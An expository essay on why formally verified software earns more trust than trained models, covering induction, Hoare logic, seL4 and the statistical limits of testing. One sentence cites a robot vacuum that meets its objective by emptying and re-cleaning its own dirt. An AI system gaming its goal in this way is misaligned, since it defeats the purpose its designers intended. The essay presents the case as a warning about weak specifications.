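# Why proved software is trusted more than systems that learn

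## Written programs and trained models

There are two main ways to make software. A programmer can write each instruction the computer follows, or a training procedure can adjust a mathematical function until its outputs match a set of examples. Payroll software is usually written, speech recognition is usually trained, and a self-driving car contains both kinds of component.

Some written programs have been formally verified, which means there is a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, an exact statement of what it must do, or must never do, for all inputs of a stated kind. A trained model is a function whose parameters came from data rather than from a programmer, and the usual evidence for relying on one is that it has behaved well on the cases people have tried. People generally trust proof more, but whether it deserves more trust depends on a distinction much older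 than computers.

### Deduction and induction

In deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are true. If every number 12 bus stops at the hospital, and the bus at the kerb is a number 12, then this bus stops at the hospital, and nobody has to ride it to find out. In induction, observed cases support a conclusion about an unobserved case without guaranteeing it. A passenger who knows nothing about routes, but has caught the 8:15 every weekday for a year and seen it stop at the hospital every time, can reasonably expect it to stop there tomorrow, though it may take a diversion.

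A deductive argument guarantees its conclusion only if its premises are true, which matters a good deal for software. If the company changed the route last week, the first bus argument keeps its logical form but has a false premise. Logicians therefore call an argument valid if true premises would force a true conclusion, and sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* explains these terms but questions the division between deductive and inductive arguments, because textbooks draw it in incompatible ways and some arguments seem to fall on both sides. An example is "It has rained every day this month; if it has rained every day this month, it will probably rain today; so it will probably rain today." The conclusion follows strictly from the premises, but it states only a probability. Statistical guarantees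 for systems that learn are much the same, in that the derivation is valid but a premise is uncertain. The dispute matters little for sorting evidence about software, where deductive evidence is a proof, whose conclusion must hold if its premises do, and inductive evidence is a set of observed cases.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, first published in 1748, argued that no chain of reasoning justifies expectations like the passenger's. Bread has nourished people before, but it does not follow that the next loaf will. Logic alone cannot justify the inference, because nature could change its course without contradiction; Hume could conceive of snow that tasted of salt or felt like fire. Experience cannot justify it either, because to argue that the future will resemble the past since it has done so until now is to assume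 what is in question. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls the missing assumption the Uniformity Principle and reports that a significant number of philosophers accept that the problem has no solution. Software engineers don't need to join that debate, but they do need its starting point, which is that past cases, however many, do not logically guarantee future ones.

### One specification, two programs

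A hospital wants software to set the dose of a drug that is dangerous in large amounts. The specification requires only that the output never exceed 10 units, whatever the input.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes a program at several levels: intention, specification, algorithm, source code, machine code and physical execution on a processor. In its example of a phone app, the intention is to stop annoying calls from call centres. The specification is more exact: the app must keep a blacklist of numbers, update it every so many days, compare each incoming call with the list, and block only the calls that match. Many algorithms could meet these requirements, and many programs could implement each algorithm. On the philosopher Raymond Turner's account, the requirements are a specification because they have authority over the product. If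 a system doesn't match its specification, someone has to correct the system, whereas they would correct a descriptive model that didn't match the system it described.

The programmer's answer to the dose specification is two lines, which act on whatever dose a prescriber has requested:

```
if dose > 10: dose = 10
return dose
```

The code contains the same limit of 10 units as the specification, and a reader can confirm that no input produces a larger dose by considering requests above 10 and then all the others. The code guarantees very little else. If a patient needs 2 units and the prescriber types 20, the patient receives 10, and the program has still met its specification. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) distinguishes verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?").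 In its example, a robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible can meet that requirement by repeatedly emptying its own container and cleaning up the same dirt.

The hospital's other version is a neural network, and nobody writes a 10 anywhere in it. The developers begin with a function f(x; θ) that turns a patient's details x (age, weight, blood results) into a dose, using a long list θ of adjustable numbers, the parameters. They also have n past records, each of which pairs a patient's details xᵢ with the dose yᵢ that a doctor gave. Training looks for parameters that make the average squared error small:

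L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)²

The parameters start out more or less random. At each step the procedure works out how L would change if each parameter moved slightly, then shifts them all slightly in the direction that lowers L. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L is the list of those rates of change and η sets the step length. The calculation passes the prediction errors backwards through the network's layers. King (2026) notes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that it can alter millions or billions of parameters simultaneously. If the doctors in the records never gave more than 10 units, the fitted function will tend to stay below 10 for similar patients, but the fitting doesn't guarantee this because the limit was only a pattern in the data. King describes machine learning as automated induction and holds that its success has not removed Hume's problem.

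Before anyone uses the network, the developers test it on records not used in training. Suppose the dose stays under 10 for all 10,000 of these records. This makes frequent overdoses unlikely, but the specification covers every input, including those the developers didn't test. Nobody has examined the arithmetic that determines the network's output for a premature baby, or for a patient whose weight a nurse entered in pounds instead of kilograms.

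Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), who worked at the car-parts maker Denso, point out in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* that test data may also differ from the data a model will receive in operation. Developers usually split one body of data into a training part and a test part, so the two resemble each other. How either relates to operational data is unknown, or developers tacitly assume that they are similar, and operational data tend to change with time. The paper proposes treating the test data as a specification and deciding their make-up in advance. For a car's camera, the specification might require 40% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights, with a required accuracy for each. On a fine day, for example, the model might have to recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles. This would be a real improvement on testing with whatever data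 were available, but it is still a weaker kind of requirement than the dose cap, because a model can meet it while mistaking one pedestrian in ten for a vehicle.

### Development by example

In 2018 the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public body that funds and plans research, published a proposal for national research policy titled *Toward new-generation software engineering to guarantee safety and reliability*. Its premise was that conventional development defines a system's operation by writing code, while machine learning defines it inductively from large amounts of data. In the proposal's example of a fault alarm, a person using conventional development decides what counts as abnormal and programs the condition, such as a temperature sensor reading above 90°C. With machine learning, a person supplies examples of normal and abnormal operation, and training finds the dividing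 line.

The usual methods of assurance depend on written logic, which the learned alarm lacks. Engineers break a conventional system down into functions and then into smaller functions, test the smallest, and work back up. If pressing button A should turn on a light and pressing button B should sound a buzzer, a tester can list the cases and check each one. JST concedes that testers can't list every case for a large written system, but a system that learned from examples offers no written logic from which to start the list. Someone testing a self-driving car would readily think of rain, fog and a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle, but might not think of a person putting their head out of a manhole. Working upwards from the parts fails as well, because a single addition to the training data can affect the behaviour of the whole system.

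Software engineering has since partly filled the gap. JST's *AIリスク対策技術* (2026), a survey of technology for countering AI risks, repeats the contrast between deductive and inductive development and adds a further paradigm, generative AI, in which people ask for software in ordinary language. It describes machine learning engineering as practised in industry but not yet fully established as a field.

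### Showing that M satisfies P

The computer scientist Jeannette Wing has put the difference in the notation of formal methods. Verification, as Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, states it, means showing that

M ⊨ P

where M is the object to verify, P is a property, and the symbol between them reads "satisfies". M might be a program whose parts run at the same time, and P the property that those parts never end up waiting for one another for ever. In the hospital, M is the two-line program and P is "for every input, the output is at most 10". An attempt at verification can end in a proof for the whole domain of inputs. It can also turn up a counterexample, an input for which the property fails, and then the programmer knows what to fix. Where the surroundings matter, verifiers add a description E of the environment and show that E, M ⊨ P. The code that runs a printer, for instance, is correct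 only relative to some account of the operating system around it.

Wing finds two changes when M is a trained model. The first is the role of probability. The model takes its inputs from an uncertain world, and P may concern averages, chances or continuous quantities that the older discrete logics do not handle, such as fairness across a population of job applicants. However, once training has ended, the dose network is a fixed piece of arithmetic that always gives the same dose for the same patient details. "At most 10 for every input" is therefore as definite a claim about the network as about the two lines, and in principle someone could prove or refute it. The difficulty is that nobody designed the arithmetic to have that property, and the network has no counterpart to the line containing the 10.

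The other change, which Wing thinks is perhaps the more significant, is the role of data. She writes the task as D, M ⊨ P, where D describes the data, including data the model has not yet seen. Many of the properties people want from a trained model, such as "the dose suits the patient", make no sense for every conceivable input. No network gets the dose right for arbitrary strings of numbers, and the hope is only that it does so for the sort of patient who will arrive at the hospital. P must therefore range over some class of data distributions, which somebody has to specify. Yet the assumptions used to describe unseen data look much like those used to build the model, and Wing asks how anyone can trust D. She suggests checking D separately with statistical tools, or starting from a description small enough to inspect by hand and refining it. Either way, D brings Hume's missing assumption,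 that new cases will resemble old ones, into the proof as a premise.

Written programs have this problem too. Wing sees the same circle around E and P in traditional verification, and King makes the general point that a proof can show what follows from a mathematical model but not that the model describes the physical world. Written programs are less exposed, however. Russell and colleagues observe that a traditional program's correctness is relative to a fixed and known model of the machine, while AI systems, especially robots, work in environments that their designers know only partly at best.

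### Reliability, grounds and trust

Three questions about the dose network are easily confused: whether it is reliable, whether anyone has good reason to think it is, and whether the hospital's staff trust it.

Reliability depends on the network and the patients it will meet. One measure is the failure rate, the probability that the system fails on one use drawn from its real conditions of use. The network's failure rate may be zero without anyone knowing, since the fitted function may never exceed 10 for any input. The absence of a proof does not cause overdoses. In a 2018 footnote, JST attributes the unease to undeveloped methods and denies that learned systems are inherently lower in safety or quality. JST also notes that the code of a learning algorithm is short, which leaves less room for bugs, and that a trained model gives its answers quickly.

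Trust depends on psychology and on how institutions work. Nurses may rely on the network because it has never failed them, and may distrust two proved lines of code because the last program from the same supplier kept crashing. Hume separated what people expect from what justifies the expectation. He accepted that people expect bread to nourish them, and thought that only a fool or a madman would dispute the authority of experience, but he wanted to know what supports the expectation. Wing moves between the two questions when she recommends formal verification as a way to increase people's trust. Verification may well increase trust, but that is a claim about people, and a proof supports its conclusion equally well whether or not any nurse has heard of it.

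The case for ranking proof above a clean record depends on the grounds for trusting each system. It can succeed even if the network turns out to be as safe on the ward as the two-line cap and the staff prefer the network. The hospital can support the cap with an argument that covers every input, whereas its support for the network is 10,000 cases and the expectation that the next patient will be like them.

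## What a proof about a program establishes

A proof about a program establishes a conditional statement: if certain things are true when the program starts, then certain things are true when it stops. The standard notation for such a statement is the Hoare triple, which consists of a precondition, a program and a postcondition:

{A} S {B}

The triple means that whenever condition A is true before program S runs, condition B is true once S has finished. The computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced the triple in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), with the braces around the program instead, and gave rules for deriving new triples from old ones. He adapted a method from Floyd's *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967). Floyd attached a statement to every arrow of a flowchart and required a separate proof for each box that if the statement on the way in is true, so is the statement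 on the way out. It follows, by induction on the number of boxes executed, that if the first statement is true, so is the last. Alan Turing had an early version of this idea in 1949. Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College quote his advice to make "definite assertions which can be checked individually", from which the correctness of the whole program would follow.

For the hospital's dose cap, the precondition is just "true", because the specification allows any request, and the postcondition is "dose ≤ 10". Hoare's rule for assignment works backwards. For B to be true after the instruction `x = f`, B with f written in place of x must be true before it. The proof then takes the same two cases as the earlier informal check:

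- If the requested dose is above 10, the program executes `dose = 10`. Writing 10 in place of "dose" in the postcondition gives "10 ≤ 10", which is always true.
- If the requested dose is not above 10, the program leaves it alone, and "dose ≤ 10" is true already.

Every request falls under one case or the other, so the triple holds. The number of cases depends on the branches in the program, not on the number of possible inputs.

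Loops need an extra rule because they may run any number of times. To use Hoare's rule, the programmer finds a loop invariant, a condition that stays true after a pass through the loop if it was true before. If the invariant is true when the loop begins, it is still true when the loop ends, however many passes that takes, and the test that kept the loop running is then false. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program starts with a remainder r equal to x and a quotient q of 0. While y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The invariant is x = r + y × q. When the program divides 17 by 5, r goes through 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q goes from 0 to 3, and the equation holds at every stage. At the end r is also smaller than y, so r and q are the correct remainder and quotient.

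Hoare's proof has no precondition, so it covers division by zero too. If y is 0, the program keeps subtracting 0 from r and never finishes. The triple is still true, because it only describes what holds if the program finishes. Hoare stated that his rules gave no basis for proving that a program terminates. Computer scientists now call this kind of guarantee partial correctness, and call it total correctness when there is also a proof of termination.

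### Binary search

Binary search finds a value, the key, in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain the key, and repeating. The list is an array a whose n entries are in increasing order, possibly with repeats, at positions 0 to n − 1.

```
low = 0
high = n - 1
while low <= high:
    mid = (low + high) / 2, rounded down
    if a[mid] < key:       low = mid + 1
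    else if a[mid] > key:  high = mid - 1
    else:                  return mid
return "not found"
```

The invariant is that every entry before position low is smaller than the key, and every entry after position high is larger. At the start, no entries lie outside the range from low to high, so the invariant is true.

Now suppose the invariant is true at the start of some pass. The loop's test guarantees that low ≤ high, so low ≤ mid ≤ high. Since low never goes below 0 and high never goes above n − 1, mid is a valid position in the array. If a[mid] is smaller than the key, so is every entry before it, because the array is sorted. The invariant therefore stays true when the program moves low to mid + 1. If a[mid] is larger than the key, so is every entry after it, and the invariant stays true when the program moves high to mid − 1. If the two are equal, the program returns mid, which is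 correct.

Floyd's method for proving termination is to find a quantity that every step decreases and that cannot decrease for ever. Here that quantity is high − low + 1, the number of positions left to search. It is a whole number that never falls below zero, and each pass that doesn't return an answer removes at least position mid.

When the loop ends without an answer, low is greater than high. Every position is then either before low or after high, so by the invariant no entry equals the key, and "not found" is correct. Because the argument doesn't depend on a particular array, it covers every sorted array, whether it has three entries or three billion, but it proves nothing about unsorted ones.

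### The midpoint on a real machine

Jon Bentley proved a version of this program correct in his book *Programming Pearls* (1986) and also tested it. Twenty years later, the software engineer Joshua Bloch reported in *Extra, Extra* (2006) that Bentley's version contained a bug. Bloch had written the same bug into Java's standard library, where it stayed for about nine years until it broke somebody's program.

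The fault is in the line that computes the midpoint. Java's ordinary integers have 32 bits and a maximum of 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. When a sum exceeds that limit, it wraps round to a negative number. If an array has two billion entries and the key is in the upper half, then after the first pass low is 1,000,000,000 and high is 1,999,999,999. Their sum should be 2,999,999,999, but the machine computes −1,294,967,297, and mid becomes −647,483,648. The array has no such position, so the Java program stops with an error. In C, the result is unpredictable.

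The proof fails at the step low ≤ mid ≤ high, which is true of the mathematical integers the proof was about. The argument is logically valid, but on a 32-bit machine it has a false premise. Academia Sinica's *A Survey of Binary Search* mentions a long debate over whether the bug belongs to the algorithm or to the integer type. The proof cannot settle that debate, since it shows only that the algorithm and the integer type are incompatible.

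Hoare recognised this difficulty in 1969 and listed three things a machine might do when a number grows too large: give no result, return the largest number it can represent, or wrap round. A proof can include an axiom for any of these, he wrote, but its conclusions then hold only on machines that satisfy the axiom. If Bentley's proof had used Java's arithmetic, it would have failed at the midpoint line, which needs low + high to be at most 2³¹ − 1, because the precondition doesn't guarantee that. The programmer could then add a precondition that the array has fewer than a billion entries, or rewrite the line as `low + (high - low) / 2`, which has the same value in mathematics and never produces an intermediate result greater than high. Repairs can be wrong too, and Bloch replaced his first fix for C in 2008 after a reader pointed out that it relied on behaviour the language standard leaves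 undefined.

The dose cap has a similar gap. Its second case assumes that any dose not above 10 must be at most 10. But the usual computer format for decimal numbers includes a special value, "not a number", for the results of operations such as 0 divided by 0, and this value is treated as neither above 10 nor at most 10. If an earlier fault puts it into the request, the two-line program passes it on.

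### Ways to get a proof

Proofs written by hand don't scale to large programs, so verifiers use software tools. Rice's theorem implies that no tool can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program meets its specification. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes how tools therefore give up full automation, coverage of all programs, or completeness.

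A verification tool is sound if every property it proves is true of the program, and complete if it can prove every property that is true of the program. (This differs from the soundness of an argument, which requires true premises.) An incomplete tool sometimes fails to prove a correct program correct, which wastes people's time. An unsound tool may report a proof for a program that is wrong, so Urban and Miné require every formal method to be sound. They add that many tools are sound only for part of a programming language, or for idealised arithmetic. A proof that assumes idealised arithmetic misses the midpoint bug.

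With a proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL, Coq or Lean, a person writes the proof and the software checks it. The logic can express almost any property a mathematician could state. Writing the proof is laborious, although the software can fill in routine steps. No procedure finds every proof, so a failed attempt doesn't show whether the program is correct. Compiler researchers used Coq to prove that CompCert, a C compiler, produces machine code that behaves as the source code does, provided the source has no undefined behaviour.

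An automatic solver can find much of the proof. The programmer annotates the code with preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants, and a tool turns these into logical formulas that together imply correctness. For binary search, one formula states that if the invariant holds with low ≤ high and a[mid] < key, then it also holds with mid + 1 in place of low. A solver such as Z3 then looks for a proof of each formula. Urban and Miné report that at one aircraft manufacturer's software group, a solver proved 95% of the formulas and people helped with the rest. A solver may run out of time on a true formula, and the developers of Lean recall in 2026 slides that minor edits to a program could break Z3's proofs.

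Abstract interpretation needs no annotations. The tool runs through the program with sets of possible values instead of single values, and it enlarges a set wherever it can't be exact. In the dose cap, the dose could at first be any number. It is exactly 10 after the branch that assigns 10 and at most 10 after the other branch, so it is at most 10 on return, which proves the property. The method is sound because the sets include every value that can occur. It is incomplete because they may also include values that can't. If x lies between 0 and 10, a tool that tracks only ranges will compute that x − x lies between −10 and 10, although it is always 0. If the program then divides by x − x + 5, the tool will warn of a division by zero that can never happen. Abstract interpretation still works on very large programs. The Astrée analyser checks aircraft code of a few million lines for run-time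 errors such as overflow, with very few false alarms, though the properties it proves are much simpler than "this search returns the right position".

Another method, model checking, explores every state of a finite model of the system. It is sound and complete for the model, but someone has to make sure the model matches the system.

### Small checkers

Finding a proof can take years, but checking one is easy if every step is explicit. Hoare set out his division proof in twelve numbered lines, each labelled with the axiom it came from or the rule and earlier lines that produced it. Checking such a proof requires comparing each line with a pattern, not understanding why the proof works, so a fairly short program can do it.

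In a proof assistant, large and complicated software may search for the steps of a proof, but a small kernel has to accept each one. If the kernel is correct, errors in the search software cannot make it accept a false statement. It therefore doesn't matter whether a logician, a careless student or an AI model wrote the proof, as long as the kernel accepts it. Lean's developers also host several independent kernels, written in different programming languages, so that a disagreement between them reveals a mistake in one. Such mistakes are rare, but they have occurred in proof checkers.

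The principle removes the need to trust whoever wrote the proof, but we must still trust whoever stated the theorem. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a blog post by the operating-systems researcher Gernot Heiser, shows how easily a specification can be too weak. Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires a list of integers in increasing order, of the same length as the input. A program that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on to the right length meets it. Requiring every number in the output to occur in the input rules that program out, but still allows the answer 0, 0, 1 for the input 1, 0, 1. The specification must also require each number to occur equally often in both lists. A kernel would accept correct proofs for any of these three specifications, but the first two don't guarantee that the program sorts its input.

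### seL4

The best-known verified program of realistic size is seL4, a microkernel (an operating-system kernel reduced to the essentials). The kernel is the part of the system with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every program on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's C code does what its specification describes. According to the seL4 Foundation's *The world's most highly assured and fastest operating system kernel*, they completed the proof on 29 July 2009, when they eliminated the last "sorry", the marker that the proof assistant Isabelle uses for a step without a proof.

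The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification states what each request to the kernel does. An executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The third description is the C program, whose meaning is defined by a formal model of the C language. One description refines another if it allows only behavior that the other also allows. To prove this, the team defined a relation between the states of the two descriptions and showed that for every step in the more detailed one, the more abstract one has a matching step that preserves the relation. They proved that the C program refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one, so the C program refines the abstract specification.

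As with binary search, most of the work went into invariants. There were more than 150, some as simple as "every backward link in this list points to the right entry", and the team had to show that every kernel operation preserves them. The model lets user programs do anything, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. Therefore, no request can crash the kernel or send it into an infinite loop, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

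The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and took 2.2 person-years to design and write. The proof has 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, 9 of which went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, a page from the research group behind seL4, compares the proof to a stack of paper half a metre high. The page says all the lines were written by hand, but Heiser's post corrects this to 165,000 and says the rest were generated automatically. Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code, and verification found another 144, many of them typing errors or misreadings of the specification.

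Few programs of this kind exist, Heiser explains, because proving them takes so much work. A 2015 study by Matichuk and colleagues found that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement it proves, so a specification twice as long needs about four times as much proof. Changes also take a lot of work. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a new feature that altered less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke invariants that the rest of the kernel relied on.

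Once the first proof existed, proving further properties took less work. The team proved integrity, meaning that a program cannot change data without authorisation, in about seven person-months, because they could work with the abstract specification and rely on refinement to extend the result to the code. Confidentiality, meaning that a program cannot learn another's information without authorisation, took longer. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* also lists availability and correct system initialisation, though it does not list every property for every type of processor. The Foundation recently announced a proof of confidentiality for 64-bit Arm processors.

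### The trusted base

The trusted base of a proof is everything that the proof doesn't establish but that has to be right for its conclusion to hold for the running system. It normally includes the specification, the model of the machine, the proof checker, the compiler and the hardware. For binary search, the trusted base included an assumption about integers that nobody had written down.

For seL4 the list is explicit. According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs assume that the following are correct:

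- about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, with a similar amount on others;
- the hardware, including the way the kernel manages its caches;
- about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel;
- devices that write to memory without going through the processor, and which could otherwise overwrite the kernel.

The Foundation argues that such a list is a strength, since anyone who wants to trust the kernel can examine a few small pieces instead of thousands of lines of code. That is fair, but the pieces are not equally well supported. The account of how the kernel's own memory accesses work rests partly on an informal argument, and the Foundation says readers must trust the team to have found all the necessary conditions. The confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could leak, which the Foundation knows is false. The model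 omits timing, and a program can sometimes infer a secret from how long an operation takes. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes work, still in progress in June 2026, to close that gap.

The specification is also part of the trusted base. In 2009, Klein and colleagues imagined a cynic objecting that a verified program has "precisely the same bugs that the specification contains", and they accepted the point. But they argued that errors in the abstract specification are easier to find, because it uses simpler concepts and is a third of the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation. Proofs of integrity and confidentiality also help, because they show that the specification itself has properties people care about.

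Further proofs can also shrink the trusted base. The 2009 theorem assumed a correct compiler. On some processors, a later proof shows that the machine code matches the C code, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. That proof uses automatic solvers, which the Foundation considers less certain than Isabelle. Aircraft software makers combine tools in a similar way. CompCert's guarantee assumes that the source code has no undefined behaviour, and Astrée proves that it has none. Urban and Miné note that properties proved about the source code then also hold for the machine code.

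Even a chain of proofs cannot establish how the physical machine will behave. If a cosmic ray changes a bit of memory while seL4 is running, the theorems about the kernel no longer describe what it will do. The seL4 Foundation accepts that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and that engineers have to support them by means other than proof.

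## Why a proof outweighs a record of successful tests

The dose network stayed within 10 units on all 10,000 test records. Its failure rate, p, is the probability that it exceeds 10 units for a randomly chosen future patient at the hospital. If the tests are independent and the records resemble future patients, the network passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A network with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have only about one chance in 22,000 of passing all 10,000 tests, so the hospital can reasonably rule out that rate. But it can't rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000, because a network with that rate would pass all the tests about 90% of the time.

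Statisticians often draw the line at 5%. The highest failure rate that would still give the network a 5% chance of passing every test satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Therefore, n failure-free tests show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

For the dose network, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.0003. If the hospital sets 100 doses a day, a network with that failure rate would exceed 10 units about once a month. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests don't establish that. To lower the bound tenfold, the hospital needs ten times as many tests, and a single failure among n tests would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

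The 95% typically means that software with a failure rate worse than the bound would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. It doesn't mean that this network's failure rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. To get a probability for this network, an assessor must take the Bayesian approach of starting with a belief about its failure rate, called a prior, and updating it with the test results.

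### One failure in a billion hours

For software that runs continuously, engineers count failures per hour. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of t hours without one is e^(−λt), so t failure-free hours give an upper bound on λ of about 3/t at 95% confidence. According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), the most frequently quoted target is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour in civil aircraft, though the rule excluded software faults. Demonstrating that rate by testing one copy would take about 3 × 10⁹ hours, or 340,000 years. The target is reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, by Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

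In 1993, Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation for NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. With a target of one failure in 10⁹ ten-hour flights, a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies the wait would be 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

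Faster testing helps some systems. If software acts once a day in service and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's figure falls to 1.3 years. Flight control software gains nothing, because it already handles ten or more inputs a second. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but that this is unlikely to be practical in every case. The dose network looks like a good candidate, since it computes a dose almost instantly and anyone can compare the result with 10. But the hospital has too few patients. A bound of one in a million needs 3 million independent records, and if the developers invent patients to make up the number, the bound applies only to patients like the invented ones.

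Developers could also repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell as programmers removed six bugs. The fitted trend implied that the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, which leaves the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the obvious way to gain confidence that it hasn't is another long period of testing.

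Another idea is to have three teams write the same program separately and let the three versions vote, so that the system fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. But a failure in one version makes a failure in another more likely, because some inputs are harder than others. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more shared failures than independence would predict. If each of the three versions fails once in a million runs, assuming independence gives the system a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹², which is therefore too low.

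Testing may not reveal the dependence either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept targets that testing can demonstrate or give up measuring reliability by experiment. Testing can demonstrate moderate targets. For example, the software-based primary protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had a target of one failure in 1,000 demands. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 failure-free tests.

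Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by the Bayesian route. For an observer who starts with a special kind of complete ignorance about the failure rate, the probability of another t hours without failure, after t₀ hours without one, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, an observer should give it a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and about a one in a thousand chance of running another million. An observer who expects a million hours after testing for only a thousand must essentially have believed that before the tests began, so most of the confidence has to come from something other than the tests.

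A good development method is one possible source of confidence, but its own record is usually short. If nothing else is known about the method, the probability that its next project will succeed after n projects, all successful, is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 11/12 after ten. A proof is another possible source. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. The seL4 proof came in 2009.

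### Tests that are not independent

The 3/n bound assumes that the tests are independent. The hospital's 10,000 records may come from 2,000 patients who each visited five times, and a network that handles a patient correctly in March will probably handle the same patient correctly in April. The bound is then tighter than the records justify.

Salako and Zhao describe such dependence with two numbers. One is x, the probability of failure on any one demand. The other is λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The probability of n successes in a row is then

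(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

If λ = x, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ = 1, all the tests have the same outcome, and the formula gives 1 − x however large n is. A system that fails on one demand in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing 100,000 tests, compared with about one chance in 22,000 if the tests were independent.

A badly designed test can have much the same effect as complete dependence. The procedure that generates the test cases may never produce a difficult one, or the program that checks the answers may accept wrong ones. A million more tests of the same kind would not reveal either problem.

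An assessor who suspects dependence rarely knows how much there is, but can still use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 75% confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000". The result is the lowest final confidence given by any prior consistent with those beliefs.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) applies the method to a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands. If the assessor holds the 75% belief and has some doubt that the tests are independent, failure-free tests at first raise the worst-case confidence that the system meets the target, but as more tests pass, that confidence peaks and then falls towards zero. This happens because a system with a small, non-zero failure rate should eventually fail, so the longer the record runs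 without a failure, the stronger the evidence that the tests can't detect failures.

Even a very small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the conclusion drawn from them. In one example, after 100,000 tests without a failure, an assessor who is certain the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.000047. An assessor who sees a 0.35% chance of positive dependence between the tests can be 99% confident only that it is below 0.1, or one failure in ten. These are worst cases, and a well-informed assessor might reasonably be more optimistic, but would need evidence about how the tests were done.

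The result changes if the software might have no faults at all. Salako and Zhao's example is a nuclear reactor protection system simple enough for an assessor to be 70% confident that it is fault-free. A fault-free system would pass any number of tests, so a long record no longer counts against it. As the tests continue, the worst-case confidence in the target of one failure in 10,000 demands rises towards

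0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9999φ)

where φ is the probability that the assessor gave to positive dependence before testing. If φ is 5%, the limit is about 93%. More tests of the same kind cannot take the assessor past it, because they can't distinguish a perfect system from a test that never reveals failures.

Conservative assessment requires many tests even when the tests are independent. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an assessor who wants 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will all succeed. If the assessor treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before testing, 4,602 failure-free tests are enough. If the assessor specifies only how likely the failure rate is to fall in each of three broad ranges, between about 39,000 and 47,000 are needed, depending on where the ranges begin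 and end.

### Every input, including an attacker's

A proof applies to every input in the program's specification, whereas a failure rate is an average over the inputs that arise in normal use. Butler and Finelli observe that a program either meets its specification or does not, and that chance enters only through the environment that supplies its inputs.

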